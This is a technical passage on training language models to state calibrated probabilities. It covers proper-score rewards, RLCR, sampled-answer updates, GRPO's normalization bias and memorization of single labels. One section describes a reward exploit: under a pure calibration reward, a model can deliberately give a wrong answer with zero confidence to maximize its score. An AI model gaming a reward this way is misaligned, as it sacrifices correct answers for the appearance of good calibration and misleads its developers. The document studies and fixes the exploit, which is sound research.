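Adding terms to the reward can also distort the prediction. In one version of the reward for live training, Hathidara added 0.1 × 4p(1 − p) to keep predictions away from 0 and 1. The sum is no longer a proper score, because its best prediction is (q + 0.2)/1.4 rather than q. That is 0.64 when q = 0.7, and 0.86 when success is certain. Calibration error still fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with all four versions Hathidara tried, so the benefit of training on outcomes was much larger than this bias.

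Hathidara also compared six reward formulas on recorded attempts and found no clear difference between them. Even absolute error, which isn't proper, did about as well as the Brier reward. The comparison scored each formula by the probability that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher prediction than a step from a failed one. This score depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can score perfectly even if all its predictions are far too high. The comparison therefore doesn't show that improper rewards can be relied on to teach a model accurate probabilities.

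### Confidence in the model's own answer

A model that predicts people's judgments can't change those judgments, but a model that answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right can make its confidence accurate by choosing a bad answer. Let r be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let c be the stated confidence. If the reward is only −(c − r)², an answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.7 gets −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, the maximum.

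Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that two earlier methods are open to this exploit. Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a reward for being right:

r − (c − r)².

If an answer has probability s of being right, reporting confidence s maximizes the expected reward, which is then s − s(1 − s) = s². This rises with s, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09.

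Log loss doesn't work in place of the squared term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The wrong answer would earn more whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scores can avoid this problem.

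RLCR trains a model's stated confidence to match the probability that its answer is correct, not the share of people who agree with it. On a factual question, a confidence of 0.7 reflects what the model doesn't know. But if an answer counts as correct when it matches one person's judgment, the best output is the majority answer, with a confidence equal to the share of people who give it. An answer of "No" with confidence 0.7 then means q = 0.3. In principle, RLCR could therefore learn population preference rates from single judgments, although Damani and colleagues tested it only on questions with a reference answer.

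Qwen2.5-7B was trained with RLCR on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.03. The same model trained only to be right was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37. That error equals its share of wrong answers, so it must have stated almost complete confidence nearly every time.

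On math problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the accuracy-trained model's answers were right, also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's main advantage there is that it needs one model instead of two. On six datasets unlike the training questions, its calibration error was still large at 0.21, though lower than the accuracy-trained model's 0.46 and the original model's 0.40.

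Most of RLCR's gain in calibration came from the reward. RLCR also prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but leaving out this discussion at test time raised the calibration error on the original task only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the discussion to the model trained for accuracy lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewarding sampled answers

A model can answer "yes" or "no" instead of writing a number, and its probability of answering yes, p, serves as the prediction. The obvious reward is 1 if the sampled answer matches the judgment and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the model's expected accuracy, which is linear in p and therefore highest at p = 0 or p = 1. When q = 0.7, always answering yes gives an expected reward of 0.70, while answering yes 70% of the time, which would reproduce the population's split, gives only 0.7² + 0.3² =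 0.58. A model trained with this reward therefore learns to give the majority answer with probability approaching 1, even when 30% of people disagree.

The developer can fix this with a small change: subtract the answer's own probability from the reward, and treat that probability as a fixed number when calculating the update. Suppose q = 0.7 and p = 0.9. A "yes" matches 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The average reward for "no" is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training makes "no" more likely. At p = 0.5 the signs are reversed and "yes" becomes more likely. At p = 0.7 the average reward is 0 for both answers, and the prediction stays where it is.

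To derive this in general, let p_a be the probability of answer a, and let m_a be 1 if a matches the judgment and 0 if not. The REINFORCE update, averaged over the answers the model might sample, is

Σ p_a (m_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a = Σ (m_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − m_a)².

The first step uses p_a ∇ log p_a = ∇p_a. The last sum is Brier's original loss, so the expected gradient is half the gradient of that loss. Since the original loss is twice (p − y)², the update is the same as the one from minimizing (p − y)². Antunes and colleagues give this derivation and credit the observation to Anthony Maio's open-source model eve-rlcd.

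Holding p_a constant is essential. If the slope calculation also included the subtracted p_a, training would maximize the average of m_a − p_a, which peaks at (q + 0.5)/2. For q = 0.7, the model would learn 0.6. The average reward is therefore a poor measure of progress with this method, since for the same q it is 0.02 at p = 0.6 and 0 at the correct value of 0.7.

The sampled update is noisier than the update from the loss because sampling the model's answer adds noise on top of the randomness of the judgment. When p = 0.7 and the judgment is yes, the Brier loss always pushes the logit up by 0.126. The reward pushes it up by 0.09 if the model sampled "yes" and by 0.21 if it sampled "no", which averages to 0.126 when weighted by the model's probabilities.

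Subtracting a baseline from the rewards reduces the noise in the updates. Yuan shows that using the average reward of G sampled answers as the baseline multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. With four answers, the expected update is three quarters as large. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, can change the direction.

Another idea is to reward each sampled answer with the Brier score of its own probability, 1 − (m_a − p_a)², again held constant. Yuan proves that this fails. With two answers and p = 0.7 for "yes", a yes judgment gives "yes" a reward of 1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 0.91 and "no" a reward of 1 − (0 − 0.3)² = 0.91. Because the rewards are equal, subtracting the baseline leaves no learning signal.

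With more than two options, training with this reward can make the model less accurate. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.75, 0.91 and 0.96, so the least likely wrong option gets the largest reward. In Yuan's single run with this reward, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 11.1% on judging the sentiment of sentences and from 50.5% to 4.4% on guessing the star ratings of reviews, where random guessing among the five ratings would be right 20% of the time. The rewards m_a and m_a − p_a both avoided this collapse in later runs.

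A proper score therefore works as a loss on the answer probability, or as a reward for a probability the model writes separately as a number. It does not work as a reward for the sampled answer whose probability it measures.

### Several sampled answers and one outcome

Cheng and colleagues derive a reward that doesn't require subtracting a known probability. They start from Brier's original loss, which for a judgment y equals 1 − 2p_y + Σ p_a². Minimizing it is the same as maximizing

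2p_y − Σ p_a².

Both terms are easy to estimate by sampling several answers to the same item. The share of answers that match the judgment estimates p_y. The share of pairs of answers that agree estimates Σ p_a², because two independent answers are both a with probability p_a². The reward is therefore twice the share of matches minus the share of agreeing pairs, and its expected value is the quantity above.

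For example, suppose the model answers yes, yes, yes and no, and the judgment is yes. Three of the four answers match the judgment, and three of the six pairs of answers agree, so the estimate is 2 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 1. If the judgment were no, the estimate would be 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.

The table shows the average rewards when q = 0.7:

| Probability of answering yes | Match | Match minus own probability | Twice the matches minus agreement |
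|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The last column peaks at 0.7, so this average reward does measure progress.

In the update, each sampled answer gets credit for its own terms in the estimate. With M answers, this credit is 2/M times the difference between its match (1 or 0) and the share of the other answers that agree with it, which estimates the answer's probability. This is the same repair as before, except that a sampled estimate replaces the known probability. To reduce noise, Cheng and colleagues then subtract a term that is calculated from the model's actual probabilities and averages to zero in the update. They say that with 32 answers per question, sampling adds less noise than the outcomes do.

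They used this method for the collision questions in their simulated world with unreliable controls. The model's squared error, summed over yes and no, was 0.0248, compared with 0.0962 for always predicting the average rate. The model also beat a predictor that ignored the map and used only the reliability stated in the question. This second comparison matters because a model could look fairly accurate just by copying the stated reliability.

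Three large commercially hosted models that report probabilities had errors between 0.1061 and 0.7884 on the same questions, all worse than the constant prediction. But Cheng and colleagues had trained their model on this type of question, while the hosted models had no such training. The result comes from the company FLock.io's report on its own product. It also doesn't show that the sampling method was necessary, because the model's answer probabilities were readable and the outcomes were known, so an ordinary Brier loss would have had the same target. The report doesn't compare the two methods.

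### Rewards and losses compared

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, compared training with a loss to training with a reward. Their model gives a probability for each option without writing any text, so it can be trained with a loss. They trained it on 12,800 items with the sum of log loss and the Brier score. In a second version, they switched after 200 steps to a reward based only on whether sampled answers were right. On 10,027 test items, accuracy was 72.0% with the loss and 71.7% with the reward. The 95% interval for the difference (reward minus loss) ran from −0.7 to +0.1 points, so the reward brought no visible benefit and at most a small drop in accuracy. Because the second version also began with the loss, the comparison did not test training with the reward from the start.

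Yuan also compared how losses and rewards affect calibration, testing on four kinds of question that were absent from the training data. The original model, trained with log loss, had an average calibration error of 0.121 after temperature scaling. Yuan then continued training it in four ways, two with rewards and two with losses, using only the results of sampled answers. All four resulting models had a calibration error above 0.121. With a separate temperature for each model, the best one only matched the original.

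In the experiment on bank messages, the reward m_a − p_a and the squared loss on the chosen option gave nearly identical accuracy. With weights to correct for how the data had been collected, the difference was 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. The derivation predicts this, since both approaches have the same target. A developer who can read the probabilities therefore has little reason to prefer the reward.

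### Overconfidence from accuracy rewards

Many developers train reasoning models only to give the right answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested what this does to answer probabilities. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 commonsense questions or 500 examples of content moderation. One version used supervised fine-tuning with log loss on the answer alone. The other reasoned first and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for the largest model, in percent:

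| Training | Commonsense accuracy | Calibration error | Moderation accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 16.8 | 81.8 | 17.3 |
| Log loss | 81.3 | 6.0 | 88.1 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy reward | 83.8 | 14.8 | 88.8 | 10.7 |
| Accuracy reward with calibration term | 82.4 | 10.6 | 88.5 | 7.1 |

The accuracy reward gave the most accurate models on both tasks but left them very overconfident. Their calibration errors, 14.8 and 10.7, are close to their shares of wrong answers, 16.2 and 11.2, as expected when a model is almost certain of every answer. The calibration error fell mainly because the model made fewer mistakes.

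The models were already overconfident before any training, so the reward was not the original cause. They gave their answer a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of sampled outputs on both tasks. Yaldiz and colleagues suspected that the answer just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. To test this, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that led to a different answer. The model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and its answer probability was again close to 1. The probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

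This also limits the comparison with log loss, because the models trained with log loss didn't reason before answering. Some of their better calibration may come from the lack of reasoning rather than from the loss.

Accuracy rewards can also make confidence less calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO and a reward for right answers. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. The straight-line reward pushes confidence in the same direction.

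The last row of the table shows the remedy that Yaldiz and colleagues propose. They keep the accuracy reward for the reasoning but train the answer's probability separately with log loss. The target is 1 if the answer is right and an even split between the options if it is wrong. This reduced the calibration error, but the average target is too high. For a yes-or-no answer with a 70% chance of being right, it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so a model that fit the target perfectly would still be overconfident by 0.15.

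Reasoning also undermines the repair for sampled answers. If the answer probability after reasoning is always about 1, subtracting it turns the rewards of 1 and 0 into about 0 and −1. The difference between a match and a mismatch is unchanged, so the model still learns to give the majority answer. The relevant probability is how often the model answers yes across all the ways it might reason about the item. A single output doesn't show this, but comparing several separately reasoned answers gives an estimate. In principle, Cheng and colleagues' method should therefore still have q as its target, with a baseline that doesn't need the exact probabilities. However, they tested it only on a model that answers without reasoning.

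## How reward normalization changes the learned probability

A model trained with a proper score can still learn the wrong probability if the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each item by their standard deviation. With one judgment per item, this division drives the model's predictions toward 0 and 1.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which goes through these steps for each item:

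1. The model writes several outputs (64 in the original experiments).
2. Each output receives a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The resulting number, called the advantage, replaces "reward − baseline" in the REINFORCE update .

All outputs in a group concern the same item, so a single judgment determines all their rewards. Step 4 therefore divides by the spread of the rewards under a yes or under a no, depending on that judgment, and these two spreads usually differ.

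Take the earlier example of four outputs that state 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with the reward 1 − (p − y)². The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 after a yes and 0.168 after a no. The averages below are for q = 0.7:

| Stated probability | Centred, yes | Centred, no | Average | Divided, yes | Divided, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
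| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.38 |

With centring alone, 0.7 has the highest average, as it should, but adding the division moves the highest average to 0.9. The large penalty after a no should keep the model from stating 0.9, but the division shrinks that penalty three times as much as it shrinks the gain after a yes.

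Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two outputs per item, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If the outputs state 0.7 and 0.9, the second has an advantage of +1 after a yes and −1 after a no, which averages to 0.4 when q = 0.7. Under any strictly proper score, the higher number has a positive average advantage whenever q is above one half, so training keeps favoring higher numbers past 0.7.

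### The effective target

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the judgment is yes, and σ₀ the standard deviation when it is no. Write r₁(p) and r₀(p) for the reward for stating p in each case, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the average rewards. The average advantage for stating p is then

(q/σ₁)(r₁(p) − μ₁) + ((1 − q)/σ₀)(r₀(p) − μ₀).

Without the division, the weights would be q and 1 − q, and a proper score would make p = q the best choice. With it, the weights are q/σ₁ and (1 − q)/σ₀. Only their ratio affects which p is best, so we can rescale them to add up to 1. The weight on yes becomes

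q* = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

The model therefore trains as if a share q* of the population said yes. In the example with four outputs, q* is 0.87, and the closest available number is 0.9. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derived the reweighted advantage for yes-or-no outcomes, and *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived the effective target for any number of outcomes.

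After some training, a model's outputs for an item usually state similar probabilities. Suppose they all lie close to p, with a small standard deviation s. The spread of the rewards is then approximately the slope of the score times s. The slopes of a smooth, strictly proper score are w(p)(1 − p) for a yes and −w(p)p for a no, so

σ₁ ≈ w(p)(1 − p)s and σ₀ ≈ w(p)ps.

The two spreads stand in the ratio (1 − p) to p, because w(p) and s cancel. This gives a simple rule in terms of odds, where the odds of q are q/(1 − q):

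odds of q* = odds of q × odds of p.

If q = 0.7 and the model already states 0.7, both odds are 7/3. Their product is 49/9, which corresponds to q* = 0.845, so training pulls a correct prediction upward. Once the model states 0.845, the target becomes 0.927, then 0.967, then 0.986, approaching 1. For q = 0.3, the target moves toward 0 in the same way. For an evenly split item, the odds of q are 1 and the target is whatever the model already states, so a prediction of 0.9 would stay at 0.9.

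If an output states a probability slightly higher than the group's average, by an amount d, its advantage is about d/s after a yes and −d/s after a no. Its average advantage is then about (2q − 1)d/s, which rises with d whenever q is above one half. The division therefore makes a proper score improper, giving it the same linear incentive as absolute error.

The rule is accurate only if the group is large enough for its standard deviation to be close to the true spread, and the stated probabilities are close enough together that the slope changes little between them. For example, with a Brier reward, q = 0.7 and stated probabilities that average 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the rule gives a target of 0.82, but the actual target is about 0.79. If the model states every probability equally often, the two reward spreads are equal and the target is q, so the distortion begins only when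 the outputs start to concentrate above or below 0.5.

The third approximation concerns the small constant that most implementations add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001, which makes no practical difference for a Brier reward at p = 0.7 with s = 0.01, where the spreads are 0.006 and 0.014. A constant much larger than the spreads would bring the target back to q, because the divisor would be almost the same after a yes as after a no.

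Dividing by the standard deviation also undoes the repair for sampled answers, which subtracts each answer's own probability from its reward for matching the judgment. Suppose the model answers yes with probability 0.7. After a yes judgment, "yes" earns 0.3 and "no" earns −0.3. After a no judgment, "yes" earns −0.7 and "no" earns 0.7. The difference between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps the prediction at 0.7, but the division removes that difference. The advantages are then identical to those from the plain reward for matching, so the model learns to give the majority answer.

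### Known rates and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on simulated data, where they knew the true rates. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, drew a yes rate for each category at random between 0 and 1, and gave each question one yes-or-no answer drawn at that rate. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

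The experiments compared standard GRPO with three alternatives that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first was GRPO without that division. The second, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's reward. The third, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second model to predict the expected reward and subtracts that prediction.

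The second task used real data and a real language model, Qwen3-4B. Biologists had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time and had measured how cells responded. The model reasoned and then stated, as a percentage from 1 to 99, the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The correct answer was yes for half the examples, and the test questions used suppressed genes that were absent from the training data. Training used four outputs per question.

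Each cell gives the result for the simulated task, then for the gene task. Ranking is the probability that a random yes item gets a higher prediction than a random no item, with ties counting half.

| Algorithm | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 / 0.292 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 / 0.036 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 / 0.040 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
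| PPO | 0.005 / 0.038 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.67 |

In the simulated task, standard GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it, as the odds rule implies. The calibration error was 0.239, about what we would expect from these predictions. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75, so a prediction of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average.

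Accuracy barely revealed this, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below one half. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have judged all four algorithms equally good, although one had lost nearly all information about how divided the answers were. The ranking score fell somewhat because the model could no longer order items on the same side of one half.

Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of the overconfidence. GRPO and PPO usually clip their updates, which limits how much one batch can change the probability of an output. In the simulated task, the three alternatives stayed well calibrated even with a very tight limit, and GRPO was overconfident even without clipping.

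The gene result probably overstates how bad a model trained with standard GRPO would be in practice. For the other algorithms, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best reward on validation data. For standard GRPO, they used the same late checkpoint to see where training was heading, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. A developer who stopped at the best validation reward would have kept a less extreme model.

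All these runs used a log reward. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for the Brier score without training a model and found the same bias. They conjectured that the bias extends to other strictly proper scores, and the cancellation of w(p) in the odds rule supports this for concentrated predictions.

### More than two outcomes

The effective target has the same form when there are several possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a large group, the division replaces the true probability q_k of each outcome k with a value proportional to q_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the spread of the rewards when k happens. The target is correct only if all the spreads are equal. If more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the true probabilities. Otherwise, it can be flatter or favor an outcome that isn't the most likely.

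For example, suppose outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The model's outputs all give C the correct 0.25 but differ slightly in how they split the remaining 0.75 between A and B. On average, they give A and B the correct probabilities too. Under the Brier score, the split affects the reward a lot if A or B happens but very little if C does, so the reward spreads for A, B and C are in the ratio 1.9 to 2.1 to 0.1. Dividing each outcome's probability by its spread and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives C 87% of the effective target.

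In this case, training shifts probability from A to B although the original split was right, rather than making the model overconfident. When C happens, outputs that split probability more evenly between A and B get a slightly better Brier score. The division makes this small difference as large as the differences after A or B. An output that gives A an extra d then has an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.35 − 0.25)d/s = −0.2d/s.

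The theorem describes the direction of an update at one moment. The spreads change as the model learns, so no single target applies to the whole of training. The theorem also assumes that all outputs in a group have the same information. Ye and colleagues' forecasting agent searches news articles before stating its probabilities, so its outputs for one question can draw on different evidence.

To test the division, they trained this agent, built on the language model GLM-4.5-Air, with and without it, keeping everything else the same within each pair of runs. The test had 3,188 forecasts. The Brier score here is Brier's original version, which ranges from 0 to 2.

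| Reward | Division | Brier score | Average log score | Unreadable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Removing the division improved both scores under both rewards. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division probably made it worse. Differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114).

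Part of the difference comes from unreadable forecasts, which get the worst possible score. Excluding them roughly halves the gap in Brier score under the Brier reward, to about 0.04, and still leaves a gap of about 0.09 under the log reward. The improvement remained significant when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were readable in both runs.

Splitting the Brier score into parts also showed that the damage was mainly to calibration, not to the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The agent trained with the division stated more extreme probabilities, so the distortion in this experiment was overconfidence.

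### Removing the division

The remedy is to skip the division in step 4 but keep the centring in step 3, since centring doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Turtel and colleagues tried this in forecasting and called it Modified GRPO. They reasoned that an overconfident forecast gains a little when right and loses a lot when wrong, and that the division removes this asymmetry.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends the same change for a different reason. On math questions with rewards of 1 and 0, the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where nearly all outputs receive the same reward. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning systems more often normalize across a whole batch. Normalizing that way should be nearly harmless here, because one item's judgment barely changes a divisor shared by a batch of several hundred items.

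Removing the division makes the updates smaller as the model's outputs converge, so a developer may need to adjust the learning rate. Removing it doesn't necessarily slow training. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. Those rewards measured the quality of open-ended answers, where the division can make a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 look like one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

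Gao and colleagues prove that centring changes the target if an output's reward depends on the other outputs in its group, because raising another output's reward also raises the average that the algorithm subtracts. Cheng and colleagues' method has this dependence, since it credits each sampled answer with its match to the sampled judgment minus the share of the other answers that agree with it. If a developer also subtracted the group's average credit, the target for q = 0.7 would be 0.8 with four answers and about 0.707 with 32. With two answers, the model would learn to always give the majority judgment.

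Gao and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained a model with nine billion parameters to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion surveys. With two outputs per question, centred rewards raised the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Crediting each output with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

During training, a developer should plot the stated probabilities to see whether they pile up near 0 and 1. A pile-up is a warning if the average proper score on held-out judgments worsens at the same time, as it did in the gene experiment. On its own, a pile-up may only mean that people are nearly unanimous about many items. Before a large run, the developer can also test a training library's default settings on the simulated task with 20 categories, which takes little compute.

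### The judges trained on 50,000 single labels

This problem could affect the main experiment on single judgments. Li and colleagues trained their judges using GRPO with 32 outputs per item. Their appendix cites the original version of GRPO but doesn't define the advantage, so it is unclear whether they divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Most of their measures would not detect the resulting overconfidence, because they use majority labels. For an item with q = 0.7, the majority label is almost always yes, so a prediction of 0.9 gets a better Brier score (0.01) than the correct 0.7 (0.09). Only the squared error against the ten votes penalizes the more extreme prediction.

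Their results contain hints in both directions. If a judge stated only 0 and 1, its Brier score and calibration error would both equal its share of wrong verdicts. For Qwen with the log reward, the two were nearly equal, at 0.1474 and 0.1472. But they were also close for the Qwen judge fine-tuned without GRPO or reasoning (0.1394 and 0.1341), perhaps because the votes on many items were nearly unanimous. The division also makes the Brier and log rewards almost equivalent once predictions are concentrated, yet Qwen's squared error was 0.0893 with the Brier reward and 0.1192 with the log reward.

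If Li and colleagues did use the division, training on single judgments can probably recover the rates better than their results suggest, and its advantage over fine-tuning on 5,000 items with ten labels each may be larger than they measured. Repeating the Brier-reward run with the division explicitly turned off would show whether this is true.

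## Keeping a network from fitting individual judgments

Predicting the true rate minimizes a proper loss only on average over new judgments. On a fixed dataset with one judgment per item, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts 1 for every item that got a yes and 0 for every item that got a no. A flexible network trained repeatedly on the same items can reach this minimum by memorizing the labels.

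Suppose 100 nearly identical items have q = 0.7, and 70 of them get a yes. Predicting 0.7 for all of them gives a log loss of 0.611 per item, while memorizing every label gives a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes the model to use any quirk that tells the items apart, such as a typo in one answer. New items have quirks too, but these are unrelated to how people judge them. If the model predicts 0.99 for a random 70% of new items and 0.01 for the rest, it gives the actual judgment a probability of only 0.01 in 42% of cases. Its log loss on new items is 1.94 and its Brier score is 0.41, compared with 0.611 and 0.21 for predicting 0.7 every time.

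A network fits individual judgments mainly when it trains on the same examples more than once. On the first pass, the network predicts each item before training on its label, so the loss penalizes overconfidence as much as it would on new data. By the second pass, the network has already moved toward each label, so confident predictions get a lower loss than they would on new data.

Memorization does more harm when each item has only one label. A model that memorizes its labels predicts each item's vote share. If the true rate is 0.7, that prediction is typically off by about 0.14 with ten labels per item and 0.46 with one.

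### Early learning and collapse

Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic study of this problem in *Deep Probability Estimation*. They took photographs of faces, gave each person a risk of an imaginary disease based on age, and randomly drew one outcome per person at that risk. They then trained a network on 16,641 faces and their outcomes, without giving it the ages or risks. The risk was age/100 in one version and age/250 in another, where the disease was rarer. They also used three real datasets, on cancer survival, rainfall and car collisions.

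The networks first learned fairly well-calibrated probabilities, then memorized the outcomes, and their predictions collapsed to 0 or 1. This order is plausibly because 1,000 labels train the network on a pattern shared by 1,000 faces at every pass, while only one label trains it on a quirk of a single face. When the researchers drew new outcomes at every pass, the predictions didn't collapse. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to train language models, drawing new answers from a known distribution at every pass. This isn't possible with real judgments, because it requires knowing q(x).

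Liu and colleagues proved that even logistic regression behaves this way. With randomly generated features, its squared error against the true rates falls during the first training steps. But if there are enough features relative to the number of items, some weighted sum of the features separates all the yeses from all the noes. Doubling those weights always lowers the training loss, so the weights grow without limit and every prediction approaches 0 or 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences, so the same mechanism can affect reward models.

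Calibrated probability estimation (CaPE) starts from the network with the lowest log loss on validation data. It then alternates between training on the individual outcomes and training on the share of yeses among training items with similar predictions. If 70% of the items with predictions near 0.9 are yeses, their target becomes 0.7. Using these targets from the beginning gave worse results, because the first predictions are essentially random and group unrelated items together.

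The table compares CaPE with simpler remedies. The face columns give the squared error against the true risks, and the other columns give the Brier score against outcomes. Temperature and Platt scaling adjust the outputs of the early-stopped network.

| Method | Faces, age/100 | Faces, age/250 | Rainfall | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 0.0421 | 0.0040 | 0.206 | 0.086 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0273 | 0.0040 | 0.202 | 0.085 |
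| Platt scaling | 0.0248 | 0.0039 | 0.195 | 0.082 |
| Average of five networks | 0.0190 | 0.0055 | 0.188 | 0.086 |
| CaPE | 0.0174 | 0.0039 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| New outcomes at every pass | 0.0114 | 0.0022 | n/a | n/a |

CaPE was the best practical method on most tests, but the much simpler Platt scaling matched it for the rarer disease and nearly matched it for collisions. CaPE also had the best Brier score for cancer survival, 0.232 against 0.233 for Platt scaling, but with only 158 test slides this difference means little.

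### Repeated passes in language models

*Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of the same name, reports that reward models memorized preference data so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over it. The developers therefore trained in two stages with one pass each, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorize individual comparisons. They trained 25 models on different subsets of the same data, so that each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They measured memorization of a comparison as the difference between the two groups in the average probability of the preferred answer. They did this for about 58,000 comparisons from one dataset and 137,000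 from another.

The models mostly memorized easy comparisons, in which people strongly preferred one answer. Training on such a comparison widened the gap between the two answers' scores without a matching improvement on similar unseen comparisons. In the first dataset, the training loss used the strength of preference, which may explain part of the effect there. The models also memorized exceptions to the general patterns they had learned, such as cases where people preferred the shorter answer. Comparisons about politically charged topics tended to get middling probabilities whether or not the models had trained on them, so memorization was less severe where people probably disagree most.

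Fine-tuning on questions with correct answers has the same problem. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration was best early in training and then worsened, while accuracy barely improved. After full training on difficult science questions, Llama3-8B answered 81.3% correctly and had a calibration error of 17.2%. That error is close to the 18.7% of questions it got wrong, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. Near-certainty becomes appropriate on such questions as the model improves, but not on questions where people's preferences are divided.

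More passes can also make the ranking of predictions worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten passes and measured how well their confidence separated good outputs from bad ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This score fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For answers A and B, let h be the model's log odds of writing A rather than B, minus the same log odds under a fixed reference model. DPO treats σ(βh) as the predicted probability that a person prefers A, where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, often 0.1. Training minimizes the log loss of these predictions.

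If many people judge the pair and 70% prefer A, the best value of βh is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so h is 8.5 when β = 0.1. With one judgment, the observed preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as h grows. At the same β, a predicted probability of 0.999 requires h = 69, which multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by about 10³⁰. No value of β stops this growth, although β is meant to keep the model close to the reference.

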